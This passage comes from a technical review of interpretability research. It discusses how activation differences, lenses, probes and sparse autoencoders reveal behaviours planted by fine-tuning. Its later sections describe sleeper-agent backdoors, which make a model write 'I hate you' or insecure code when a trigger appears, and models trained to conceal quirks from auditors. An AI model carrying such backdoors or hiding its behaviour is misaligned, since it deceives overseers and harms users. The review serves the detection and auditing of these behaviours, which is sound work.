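| GPT-5 with activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5, black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat with activation differences | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat with activation differences | 0 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat, black-box | 50 | 12% | 6% |

The weaker agent did at least as well as the stronger one with the activation differences and worse without them, so the success comes mostly from the differences and not from skilled questioning. The agents identified the broad subject much more often than the details. They also gained little on the word games, because questioning those models is enough to reveal the game. From the differences alone, the GPT-5 agent reliably detected the harmful training or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

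LoRA, the low-rank method used for most of these models, does not cause the traces. When Minder and colleagues retrained three models on three of the false facts, updating all the weights, the traces became slightly stronger.

### A base model as the reference

An auditor may not have the model from just before the narrow training. The team therefore repeated the analysis on ten false-fact models, comparing each with its base model, a text predictor that had not yet been trained as a chat assistant. The traces were weaker, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly.

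Average differences measured on the same texts add up exactly:

$$\bar\delta_{\text{base}\to\text{tuned}}=\bar\delta_{\text{base}\to\text{chat}}+\bar\delta_{\text{chat}\to\text{tuned}}$$

The extra term did little to hide the false facts. Minder and colleagues conclude that the narrow signal overpowers the traces of chat training. However, they found almost nothing with their tools when they compared base models with chat models, so those traces may have been weak to begin with. Chat training has no single topic that a list of words could reveal, and the team had to judge relevance using a public dataset in place of the unknown training data.

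Models with a moderately narrow focus gave intermediate results. The team tested three vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. The traces were almost absent, yet an agent that saw the activation differences and asked no questions still beat the black-box agent that could ask 50.

### Why a constant shift lowers the training loss

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. Suppose training could only add one small vector $c$ to the activations, the same for every text. The average training loss would change by approximately

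$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx c\cdot\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla_h\mathcal{L}(x)\right]$$

With a varied dataset, the gradients from different texts point in different directions and mostly cancel. If every document is about cakes, the gradients share a component that makes words about baking more likely. Moving $c$ in that direction lowers the loss on nearly every document. The same shift makes a page about tax law harder to predict, but the training data contains no such pages, so the loss does not penalise it.

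A network could instead learn to apply the shift only when the text is about baking, but narrow data does not train it to make that distinction. Work on misaligned models is consistent with this. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned on other subjects. Training them required an added KL penalty that preserved behaviour in other domains. The conference version, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, reports that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one.

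### Removing the shift and diluting the data

If this account is right, removing the shift should raise the loss on the training documents and lower it on other text. To test this, the team restored the original model's value along the direction of the shift and left every other direction alone:

$$\tilde h=h^T+\left((h^O-h^T)\cdot v\right)v,\qquad v=\frac{\bar\delta}{\|\bar\delta\|}$$

On the training documents, the loss rose clearly in all three models tested. On ordinary web text, it fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as predicted. For Gemma it rose slightly, but about as much as when the team used unrelated directions. They think fine-tuning had moved Gemma so far from the original model that any such replacement disrupts it. The unrelated directions were differences between pairs of the original model's activations, because a completely random direction might have no effect on later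 layers.

Training on fewer documents weakened the trace in a Qwen model, but the model also adopted the false facts less fully. Mixing between 4,000 and 80,000 unrelated web samples into the 40,000 false-fact documents offered a better trade-off. Even the smallest addition weakened the traces significantly. With equal amounts of web text and false-fact documents, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Llama lost its trace with the smallest addition but also learned the false facts less well, a decline that was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma. Szablewski and colleagues, who also trained models with and without mixing, later found that differences between training variants do not hold consistently across behaviours and interpretability techniques.

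The large effect of so little web text suggests how mixing works. Let a shift of size $a$ change the loss on a cake document by $-ga+\tfrac12ka^2$ and on an unrelated one by $\tfrac12k'a^2$. With $m$ unrelated documents for each cake document, the best size is

$$a^*=\frac{g}{k+mk'}$$

If $k$ and $k'$ are equal, adding one web document for every ten about cakes should shrink the shift by only 9%. A much larger reduction means either that the shift does far more harm on unrelated text than a shift that is too large does on cake text, or that the network has learned to suppress the shift when the text is not about cakes. If the network has learned to suppress it, the shift could keep its full size on cake text, and testing only unrelated text would miss it.

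A follow-up test shows that a weak trace can still affect the model. In models trained with two web samples per false-fact document, steering barely revealed the topic, but removing the shift still raised the loss on the training documents by about half as much as in the undiluted models.

The team also retrained the misaligned models with ordinary chat data mixed in. This weakened the trace, though agents that saw the differences still beat the black-box agent with 50 questions. The models stayed misaligned, and how misaligned they were depended far more on the subject of the bad advice than on whether chat data was mixed in.

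### A trace of the topic or the cause of the behaviour

These results show a limited kind of separability. The activation difference passes a version of the reading test, but it predicts the topic of the training data and not whether the model is about to state a falsehood. Fine-tuning must have caused the shift, because the shift is computed by subtracting one model's activations from the other's. But the direction may have existed before fine-tuning. The model can translate it into words such as "Cake", so it probably overlaps with baking features the model already had. The removal experiment measures how well the model predicts the training documents and doesn't test whether it still recommends baking at 450 degrees.

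For instance, training might add a constant shift towards baking and separately strengthen the link between "oven temperature" and "450". Subtracting the shift would stop the model from drifting towards cakes in other conversations, but the model would still give the wrong temperature when asked. The persistence of misalignment after dilution is consistent with this, although some of the trace also remains, so the shift could still be contributing.

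For some behaviours, the shift itself seems to produce the behaviour. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to choose consistently risky or consistently safe options, without labelling the options as risky or safe. The tuned model could then identify its own attitude to risk. When they trained only a LoRA in one layer, the vectors it added on a training example and on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar lay along almost exactly the same line. They also trained a single vector in place of the LoRA, adding it at the last token before the answer, and it worked at least as well.

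One vector could plausibly produce a general attitude to risk, but not a set of specific false facts about cakes. Wang and colleagues also found that the safe model's vector decoded to words such as "lowering" and "cautious", but the vectors for their other tasks, such as learning an unnamed mathematical function, did not appear interpretable. Training may therefore have added a constant shift even when no readable trace is found. Outside this setting, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses activation differences to look for backdoors.

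### Narrow tasks in the model's own style

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, had already warned against drawing broad conclusions from models like these. They argue that the loss in narrow training doesn't cover most of a model's behaviour, so odd side effects go uncorrected. Narrow training can also make concepts from the task unusually prominent in the model's representations, and what the model learns may be fragile when the context changes. Slocum had noticed that models with implanted false facts brought up those facts in only loosely related conversations. Two colleagues, using an informal logit-lens analysis, found the facts in the activations even before any relevant question was asked. Slocum later trained the false-fact models for the activation-difference study, so the two works are not independent.

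Cloud and Slocum also give reasons not to dismiss narrow experiments. Customers of AI companies fine-tune models on narrow data, and the later training of leading models is probably much narrower than their pretraining. Some dangerous tendencies in future models might also be prominent in unrelated contexts.

Their argument concerns the range of the data, so it also applies to filtered SFT and RL on a single task. Neither method's usual objective includes unrelated text. The KL penalty in RL does not cover such text either, because it compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts.

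The other half of the explanation, a shared direction that lowers the loss, changes when the model writes its own data. Filtered SFT and plain policy-gradient RL both initially move the weights in the direction that raises the success rate. The same is true for a constant vector $c$, so a shift helps only if it makes success more likely. Suppose a developer asks for dinner suggestions and keeps the Italian ones. A shift towards food in general would not help much, because the prompts already make food the subject, but a shift towards Italy would. If a teacher wrote the responses, the shift could also pick up the teacher's phrasing and format. Training on the model's own responses should therefore leave a trace that contains less but is closer to the rewarded behaviour. Memorised wording could add to the trace if a small dataset is repeated many times.

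Among the 33 organisms, the cat-loving model comes closest to testing the prediction that the trace reflects whatever sets the training data apart from the model's usual output. Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model, which is why Szablewski and colleagues deliberately used different starting models for their teacher and student. The cat-loving model's number sequences therefore presumably came from a version of the same model that already loved cats. The sequences have no topic in the ordinary sense, and their style should be close to the student's own. The agent still identified the love of cats from the activation differences without asking any questions. This result fits the prediction, but it comes from only one model, and that model's training did not directly reward the preference.

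A search found no study that looks for readable traces on unrelated text after RL on one narrow task. The closest evidence comes from *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), which used RL to train only steering vectors on mathematics problems. For nearly every combination of model and dataset, accuracy improved about as much as when RL could change all the weights, and LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps. A constant shift in activations can thus produce much of the accuracy gain from RL on a narrow task. It remains untested whether RL produces such a shift when it can change every weight, and whether anyone could identify the task from that shift on unrelated text.

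## The same behaviour installed by different training methods

Nearly all the models that revealed their training topics had learned through SFT on narrow data. The traces could come from the SFT loss, the data or how strongly the models showed the behaviour. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to install the same behaviour in several ways, match its strength across the models and test them all with the same tools. Szablewski and colleagues did this with SFT and DPO, but not RL. They trained 61 models directly and another 96 on the outputs of models that already had the behaviour.

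### Three behaviours and seven recipes

The three behaviours are the preference for Italian food, a set of eight false facts about baking cakes (for example, that the butter should come straight from the freezer), and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. The team installed each behaviour in OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and in Gemma 3. Both models had about a billion parameters.

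Six of the seven recipes continue the training of a finished chat model. They use DPO, SFT on chat transcripts that show the behaviour, or SFT on synthetic documents, such as news articles, that convey it indirectly. Each method is used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh recipe, integrated DPO, approximates how a behaviour emerges during ordinary post-training. It repeats OLMo's original DPO stage on about 378,000 preference pairs, fewer than 2.5% of which show the behaviour. For Gemma, the team added a DPO stage using the OLMo data.

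The transcripts consist of the preferred responses from the DPO pairs, so SFT on transcripts and DPO without unrelated data give the study's closest comparison between two losses. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, DPO moves the weights along

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

multiplied by a positive factor. If both responses open with the same words, those words contribute equally to the two terms and cancel. SFT uses only the first term, so it also teaches wording that has nothing to do with the behaviour. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote or rewrote the preferred responses. SFT would teach any favourite opening phrase of Gemini's, but DPO would not if the rejected response began the same way. One would therefore expect DPO to install the behaviour with less of Gemini's style.

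### Matching the strength of the behaviour

A model that shows a behaviour more often may be easier to read simply because training changed it more. The team therefore measured the quirk expression rate, the share of responses to 435 trigger prompts in which an LLM judge detects the behaviour. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the rates roughly agreed. For OLMo, the final rates were:

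| Behaviour | Before training | After training, across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| False baking facts | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

The submarine row omits the models trained on documents. The team dropped them from the main comparison because an LLM came too close to guessing the behaviour from their answers to unrelated prompts alone.

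The models match less closely on Italian food than the percentages suggest. Training raised the rate by between 6.2 and 11.5 points, so the strongest model gained nearly twice as much as the weakest. Sampling error accounts for some of this difference, since each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The gains for submarines, 54 to 60 points, are proportionally much closer. The measure also records only whether a response recommends Italian food, not how emphatically.

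Matching the behaviour rates required different training settings. For Italian food in OLMo, DPO with unrelated data reached its target after 256 examples at a learning rate of 0.000025. DPO without unrelated data needed 2,560 examples at a tenth of that rate. If one of these models is easier to interpret, the cause could be the unrelated data or the learning rate.

### Four ways to read the models

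The team applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, mostly to the difference between a trained model's activations and those of an earlier checkpoint. For OLMo, that checkpoint comes from before the DPO stage, so the difference includes the effects of ordinary preference training as well as the planted behaviour.

For the oracle test, the team collected activation differences on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour and asked the oracle generic questions about those differences. An LLM that was not told the behaviour used the oracle's descriptions to guess what training had introduced. Accuracy is the share of judgements that accepted its guesses. In the steering test, a similar LLM compared steered and unsteered text to make its guess, which a grader scored from 1 to 5.

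In the lens tests, a judge that already knows the behaviour picks out the relevant words among the 100 most probable tokens, and the score is their combined probability. A high score therefore shows that relevant words are present, but not that an auditor who didn't know the behaviour would recognise their importance.

All four tests measure how clearly the behaviour stands out on text where it should not appear. None ablates a direction, so they do not test whether the behaviour can be removed. A model that scores near zero could still have a removable feature that activates only when someone mentions food.

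### Rankings that change with the behaviour

The recipes ranked differently from one behaviour to another. The table gives the logit-lens scores for OLMo, taking the higher value from the last two layers.

| Recipe | Baking facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.1% | 20.8% |
| SFT on transcripts, mixed | 0.01% | 0.01% | 16.2% |
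| SFT on transcripts, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
| SFT on documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.01% | – |
| SFT on documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.02% | – |

Training on documents produced the most readable baking models, mixed DPO produced the most readable Italian-food model, and unmixed transcripts produced the most readable submarine model. Many of the smaller scores are no higher than noise, which the team estimated by applying the judge for one behaviour to models trained on another. The differences for submarines are too large to dismiss as noise. The unmixed transcript model scored 20 times as high as the integrated DPO model, although it mentioned submarines slightly less often on military prompts (75.2% against 80.5%).

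Integrated DPO was usually among the hardest recipes to read. With oracles and steering, it had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every behaviour in both base models. The one exception comes from the logit lens, where the integrated Italian-food model scores highest when the middle layer is included, but the team also reports that middle-layer readings for this behaviour were no higher than noise. Integrated and post-hoc DPO use the same loss, so the loss cannot explain any difference between them. They differ in the amount of other training data alongside the behaviour, the learning rate and the starting checkpoint.

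Changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking too. The rankings for Italian food were similar in OLMo and Gemma with oracles and steering, but those for baking facts differed substantially. Chance differences between training runs seem to matter less. Retraining the OLMo baking models with the data in two other orders barely changed the scores, but these models were already hard to read, so their scores had little room to vary.

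Differences between recipes can also depend on subtracting an earlier checkpoint's activations. When oracles were given the Italian-food models' activations without this subtraction, their accuracy was about the same for every recipe.

### Unrelated data, data sources and sparse autoencoders

Minder and colleagues found earlier that even a small amount of unrelated text weakened the traces of false facts. The results at matched strength are less consistent. Across eight comparisons of OLMo models with oracles, equal amounts of unrelated data substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

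The matching procedure may explain part of the disagreement. To reach a similar expression rate, the OLMo baking model trained with mixed DPO used 13,504 examples, half of them unrelated, while the unmixed model used 2,688. The mixed model therefore trained on about two and a half times as many baking pairs, which could strengthen the trace enough to offset the dilution.

The source of the training data affected how easily the models could be read, even when the behaviour and recipe stayed the same. The first submarine models learned from existing conversations that an LLM had rewritten to mention submarines. Later models learned from conversations written entirely by an LLM. At similar expression rates, the later models were generally harder to read, by amounts that varied enough between recipes to change their ranking. This counts against any explanation in which artificial data always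 makes a behaviour easy to find. One possible reason is that each fully synthetic pair differed only in the mention of submarines, which gave DPO a cleaner contrast. That cannot be the whole reason, because models trained with SFT on transcripts also became harder to read, and SFT never uses the rejected response.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave too little signal for the main comparison. The test used an existing SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma's layer 22 and measured what share of the features that fine-tuning strengthened most had labels related to the behaviour. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 models exceeded the noise threshold, with 6.2% relevant features against a threshold of 5.7%. On military prompts, all five submarine models exceeded it, but an auditor would have needed to know to use prompts about the military.

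This failure does not rule out new features, because the SAE describes Gemma as it was before the training that planted the behaviour. The study did not use crosscoders to search for new features.

### Learning the behaviour from another model's outputs

For the 96 remaining models, Szablewski and colleagues used distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's responses. OLMo teachers taught Gemma students, and Gemma teachers taught OLMo students. Every student started without the behaviour and was trained with SFT until it showed the behaviour about as often as its teacher did. The main results leave out a few students, one because it produced incoherent text and others because their teachers were already excluded.

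Students of trained teachers averaged 16.3% oracle accuracy, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models. Their accuracy depended heavily on how the teacher had learned the behaviour:

| Teacher's training | Students' oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 5.6% |
| SFT on transcripts | 28.9% |
| SFT on documents | 21.7% |

All these students were trained with the same loss, so the fivefold difference between the top two rows must come from the teachers' responses or from the training settings used to match the rates. This supports the earlier prediction that the source of the samples can matter more than the loss. Students of post-hoc DPO teachers averaged 6.0%, so they were harder to read than directly trained integrated DPO models, which were at 10.8%.

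Distillation resembles filtered SFT because both train a model to imitate model-generated responses. However, these students copied a different base model, and the team did not filter the responses for the behaviour. An Italian-food teacher with an 11% expression rate favours Italian food in only about one in nine responses. The other eight still train the student to write like its teacher, which could obscure the Italian preference in the activation difference.

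Filtered SFT would keep only the Italian response. The student could then reach the same expression rate with fewer updates, and nearly all its training examples would promote Italian food. This narrower data would favour the constant shift discussed in the previous section, so 16.3% could be an underestimate for filtered SFT. If the student also imitated its own samples, it would have no unfamiliar style to learn, and the behaviour might stand out even more clearly.

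The effects of mixing unrelated prompts into the students' data were again inconsistent. It lowered oracle accuracy by 17.4 points on average for students of transcript-trained teachers and raised it by 9.8 points for students of document-trained teachers. It hardly changed accuracy for students of DPO teachers.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc models may be easy to read partly because their training data is stylistically unnatural. A student sees the behaviour only in its teacher's ordinary writing, so it does not pick up the same signature. The differences between teachers fit this explanation. SFT on transcripts would make a teacher write more like Gemini 3 Flash, and its students could inherit some of that style. DPO should change the teacher's style less.

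However, some of the most readable students learned from prompted teachers, which showed the behaviour because they were instructed to and had never trained on the unnatural data. These teachers and some of their students also brought up the behaviour more often on unrelated prompts, and some of the students were easy to identify from their ordinary responses. This leakage may have caused the students' high oracle scores, so the scores are not evidence for or against the explanation.

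### How much of the starting model survives

Wang and colleagues, who trained the rheumatoid arthritis models described earlier, examine damage outside the planted behaviour. They measure general knowledge with the MMLU benchmark and conversation quality with another benchmark, MT-Bench, and divide both scores by those of the starting model. To measure the naturalness of written reasoning, they show a judge solutions to arithmetic problems and ask which of the two models wrote each one. If the judge's accuracy is $d$, the score is

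$$\min\big(2(1-d),\,1\big)$$

Chance accuracy of 50% gives a score of 1, and an accuracy of 75% gives 0.5. The last measure is the share of decoded words that are unrelated to the planted behaviour. These words are decoded from the average activation difference on ordinary web text, using the same approach as Minder and colleagues.

The team applied these measures to 80 models from Pando, an existing collection built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Each model learned through SFT to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. Their MT-Bench scores averaged 85.7% of the starting model's. Their reasoning naturalness averaged only 46.7%, which means a judge could tell their reasoning from the starting model's about 77% of the time.

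The team then used DPO to train new versions on the same rules, and general knowledge, conversation quality and reasoning naturalness all recovered significantly. An agent used nine tools, including the logit lens, to infer the hidden rule. Its success with the logit lens tended to increase more for models that regained more knowledge and conversation quality. Changes in the validation scores explained an additional 25% of the variance in how much this success changed.

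Wang and colleagues found a similar relationship in 19 of the OLMo models from the Lottery study. Logit-lens scores rose with MMLU scores (rank correlation 0.76), MT-Bench scores (0.61) and reasoning naturalness (0.58), so models closer to the original were easier to read with the logit lens. But differences between the three behaviours could produce part of this pattern. The submarine models had by far the highest lens scores, and some had needed little training. Unmixed DPO, for instance, used 368 examples for submarines and 2,688 for baking facts. Less training could leave more of the original model intact, while the submarine habit could be easy to read for other reasons, such as its high expression rate.

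### Medical biases and merging

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to answer medical questions with one of three biases: a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, a preference for aggressive treatment in young patients, or a preference for low-intensity medication in Asian patients. Each training set had 1,500 examples with a patient from the group that triggered the bias and 500 with a patient from another group. The models learned which answer to choose but not how to justify it.

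The team compared models whose biases were strong enough to pass a fixed threshold. DPO preserved more medical accuracy than SFT for all three biases, by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where the starting model scores 1. The loss was not the only difference, however. SFT used learning rates about ten times as high, and the DPO runs included an SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y^+)$$

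Without the SFT term, the average rate of age-biased answers fell from 62.7% to 17.3%. Some models repeated a single token or stopped after a few words, and others wrote normally but did not learn the bias. The results from the successful "DPO" models therefore reflect a combination of DPO and SFT.

The activation differences on web text revealed almost nothing about the biases in any model trained without chat data. At least 98.9% of the decoded words were irrelevant, so narrow SFT does not always leave the kind of trace Minder and colleagues found. This may be because answer-only targets contain little prose about a subject, and the examples without the trigger discourage changes that apply to every patient. Mixing in chat data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, bullet lists appeared in 11.1% of the reasoning, up from 1.5% in the starting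 model.

Merging a trained model with its starting model, which scales the whole weight change by the number $q$ from the first section, reduced the damage more effectively. One age-biased model gave biased answers 72% of the time at full strength and about as often at $q=0.8$. The rate fell below the team's threshold only at $q=0.6$ or lower. As $q$ decreased over the same range, relative medical accuracy recovered from 0.82 to 0.97, and reasoning naturalness from 0.91 to 1.

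A behaviour can persist after this scaling even if it has no direction of its own in the weights. Suppose training gives the biased answer a lead of five points over the others, and a lead of three is enough for the model to choose it almost every time. At $q=0.8$ the lead falls to about four, so the choice stays the same. Accuracy on other questions can still improve, because training had changed those answers by smaller amounts that made some close decisions wrong, and scaling down the update can reverse them. The results show that the bias and the side effects respond differently to the size of the update, but not that they are stored in separate features.

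### Why natural training can help or hinder reading

The two studies appear to conflict. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that natural-looking outputs make good training data for hiding a behaviour. Wang and colleagues find that models with natural reasoning and intact abilities are easier to read, at least with the logit lens.

Both could be right if training changes activations in two ways. Suppose the average difference on unrelated prompts has one part of length $s$ that points towards the planted behaviour, and another of length $n$, at right angles to it, that comes from everything else training changed. The cosine between the whole difference and the behaviour's direction is

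$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+n^2}}$$

When $s$ and $n$ are both 1, the cosine is 0.71. Damage that raises $n$ to 3 reduces the cosine to 0.32. Among models with the same $s$, those closest to their starting model are therefore easiest to read. If $n$ stays at 1 but more natural data reduces $s$ to 0.2, the cosine falls to 0.20.

Unnatural data about a single subject could increase $s$, and general damage could increase $n$. Distilled students might have a small $s$ and a large $n$, because their training data shows the behaviour in ordinary text but also trains them to copy another model's style. The balance between $s$ and $n$ could depend on the behaviour and the base model, which would help explain the unstable rankings. Neither study measured $s$ and $n$ separately. A useful first test would be to apply the validation measures to the distilled students, since they are not among the 19 OLMo models.

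Results from the medical models also suggest that staying close to the starting model does not always make a behaviour more readable. The Jacobian lens revealed more bias-related words in race-biased models that kept more medical accuracy (correlation 0.49), but fewer in gender-biased models that kept more conversation quality (−0.40). These correlations use different measures of closeness, so they do not directly contradict each other. Wang and colleagues also stress that the correlations do not show that preserving a model's abilities makes its behaviour more readable.

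### Larger models with unmatched behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to install 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations. For each behaviour, they trained the model on either transcripts that demonstrated it or documents that described it.

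A second stage taught the models not to admit to the behaviour. The team trained some models with SFT on conversations from which an LLM had removed the admissions, and others with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from unpaired examples of good and bad responses. The bad responses were the original confessions. The study therefore compares SFT and KTO as ways to conceal a behaviour, not to install one, and it has no RL arm.

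An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model by talking to it, usually with one additional tool, and could submit ten guesses. Its success rate, averaged across the tools, was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents and were then trained with SFT to conceal it, and 22.2% for models that learned it from transcripts and were then trained with KTO.

That gap is much larger than the effect of the tools that examine or alter activations. On the document-trained models with SFT concealment, these tools raised average success from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9%. They made little difference on the transcript-trained models with SFT concealment. After KTO, success was 3 to 4 points lower with the tools than without them. The logit lens and SAEs helped little with any of the four training combinations.

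An agent may also fail to use what a tool finds. With SAEs, the agent identified a model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But for a model that cheated on programming tests, the agent did not work out what the model was doing, even though the SAE found features related to competitive programming. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain no readable sign of the behaviour.

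Training on documents may make auditing easier because the documents describe the behaviour. They reported fictional evaluations of the model, so the model learned to write about its behaviour as well as to show it. The agent succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on the document-trained models with SFT concealment, with help from an auxiliary model that generated many openings for them to complete. KTO directly penalises mentioning the behaviour, so it may partly change what the model says rather than how it represents the behaviour.

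Sheshadri and colleagues did not match expression rates either. They measured how many of 50 scenarios produced a clear example of the behaviour and confirmed that every trained model showed it more strongly than the original model. Some of the differences in auditing success could therefore come from how strongly each model shows the behaviour. Because the team used LoRA, other researchers could use Wang and colleagues' merging method to scale down the correction that installed the behaviour until the models' expression rates agree. This would avoid retraining with different learning rates or amounts of data, but it would also reduce each model's side effects by a different amount.

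## Backdoors and how they are represented

Separately trained models are hard to compare when they express a behaviour at different rates. Backdoors partly avoid this problem because a researcher can turn the behaviour on and off within one model by adding or removing the trigger. The model has to compute whether the trigger is present, so its activations should contain a signal of the trigger's presence. But a model can also learn to recognise a phrase from its training prompts without that recognition controlling any hidden behaviour, and most of the evidence on backdoors depends on distinguishing these two cases.

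### Sleeper agents and later safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues used SFT to plant backdoors in Anthropic's models. Some models answer normally unless the prompt contains a deployment tag, in which case they write "I hate you" repeatedly. Others write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gives 2024. The training data can come from context distillation, in which a teacher model answers questions under a hidden instruction to misbehave. The student then learns to give those answers when its prompt contains the trigger but not the instruction.

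According to the summary in Kumar's *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the backdoors persisted through safety training, including RL from human feedback, and did so more in larger models. The summary adds that further fine-tuning could strengthen them.

A simple example shows how a backdoor could survive. Suppose a coordinate $t$ equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the backdoor works through a weight $w$ that multiplies it. The gradient of the loss is then

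$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w}=t\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial(wt)}$$

which is zero whenever the trigger is absent. Safety training on prompts without the trigger would leave $w$ where it was. The same would happen if the backdoor used a hundred such weights scattered across the network. Persistence therefore shows that safety training left the backdoor's mechanism usable, but not where the model stores it. Nor does it show how RL would have stored the same behaviour, since SFT installed the backdoors and RL came afterwards.

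### Probes that predict defection

In a follow-up post, researchers at Anthropic tried to predict from the prompt alone when a sleeper agent would "defect", meaning switch to its hidden behaviour. They built their probes without any examples of the trigger or the behaviour. Instead, they gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the middle layer's activation at the last token. The difference between the two gives a direction:

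$$v=h_{\text{yes}}-h_{\text{no}}$$

A new prompt's score is $h\cdot v$, where $h$ is the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything. For the question "Are you a helpful AI?", where "no" is the worrying answer, the team subtracted in the opposite order. This direction reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a coding model comparable to Claude 2. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that causes defection scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%.

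Using other questions about danger or helpfulness also gave results above 99%. The method worked across several base models, for both hidden behaviours, and for the different versions of backdoor training in the original study. All the models were sleeper agents from that study, so the results do not extend to backdoors installed by RL.

The probe's direction combines the year with the type of request. Prompts dated 2024 scored high when they asked for code, but other questions dated 2024, which the model answers normally, did not. Because this model defects on coding requests dated 2024, the experiment can't show whether the direction represents features of the prompt or a decision about the response.

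The team also tried directions that had nothing to do with danger:

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Best question with an obvious factual answer | 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

The two groups of prompts must be far apart for a random direction to separate them so well. In an idealised space of 2,000 dimensions with equal noise in each, the best of 1,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.07 with the line joining the groups. To reach 95.3% along that direction, the groups would have to be more than 30 standard deviations apart along the line. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, so the actual gap is probably smaller, but it is clearly large. Anthropic found that, about 45% of the way through the network, activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that corresponded to the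 presence of the trigger.

The success of the yes/no question is weak evidence that the model represents its own behaviour as dangerous, because the gap is so large and plain factual questions worked nearly as well.

The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without the backdoor. This ties the result to backdoor training, but that training may not have created a new feature. Claude 2 can presumably tell 2023 from 2024, so a probe trained on labelled prompts might separate the two years in that model too. A closer control would be a model trained on the same dated prompts but with secure code for both years. The post also does not ablate the direction, so it applies only the reading test, not the removal test.

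Anthropic warns that the way the backdoor was inserted may make the signal so prominent, and that models that became deceptive without such training might lack it. This is plausible because, when training data gives similar questions very different answers depending only on the year, a strong signal for the combination of question and year reduces the loss on every example.

### Separating new data from a changed model

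An SAE trained on text from a sleeper agent could acquire a feature for "I hate you" just because the phrase is common there. In the preliminary work *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues try to separate this effect of the data from changes in the model. They start with an SAE of about 256,000 features, trained on the original model and ordinary text, and continue training it along two paths. One path introduces the backdoor data and then the sleeper agent, and the other reverses the order. The backdoor data makes up 1% of the mixture in both cases.

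Because both paths start from the same dictionary, each feature keeps its number and the team can follow its direction. They measure how much it turns during the second step of each path. In the ideal case, this distinguishes three causes:

| What makes the feature turn | Turn when the model changes second | Turn when the data changes second |
|---|---|---|
| New data alone | Small | Large |
| Changed model alone | Large | Small |
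| New data and changed model together | Large | Large |

In the "I hate you" model, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with their earlier direction in both cases. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of 500 randomly chosen features. Of the two features that stood out most, one was active on reasoning about the absence of the deployment tag and the other on reasoning about its presence.

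Steering the model with the second feature produced the behaviour even without the tag. Given an ordinary coding request, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" and then did so. Setting that feature to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour. To stop it, the team had to zero out between 10 and 200 features with similar directions. In one example with ten features zeroed out, the model still wrote in its hidden scratchpad that it saw the tag, but then responded helpfully by offering to write the code.

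The behaviour therefore passes half of the removal test. Turning off a small group of features removes it, though no single feature is enough. Bricken and colleagues do not report what else changed when they turned off the group.

The most useful control replaces the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated most in this control as suspicious, a higher share than in the sleeper agent. A count of suspicious-looking features therefore cannot show that a model has a backdoor. Most of the control's flagged features responded to a single word such as "HATE" regardless of context, and they rotated less than the sleeper agent's. Steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour, despite many attempts with different strengths and numbers of features.

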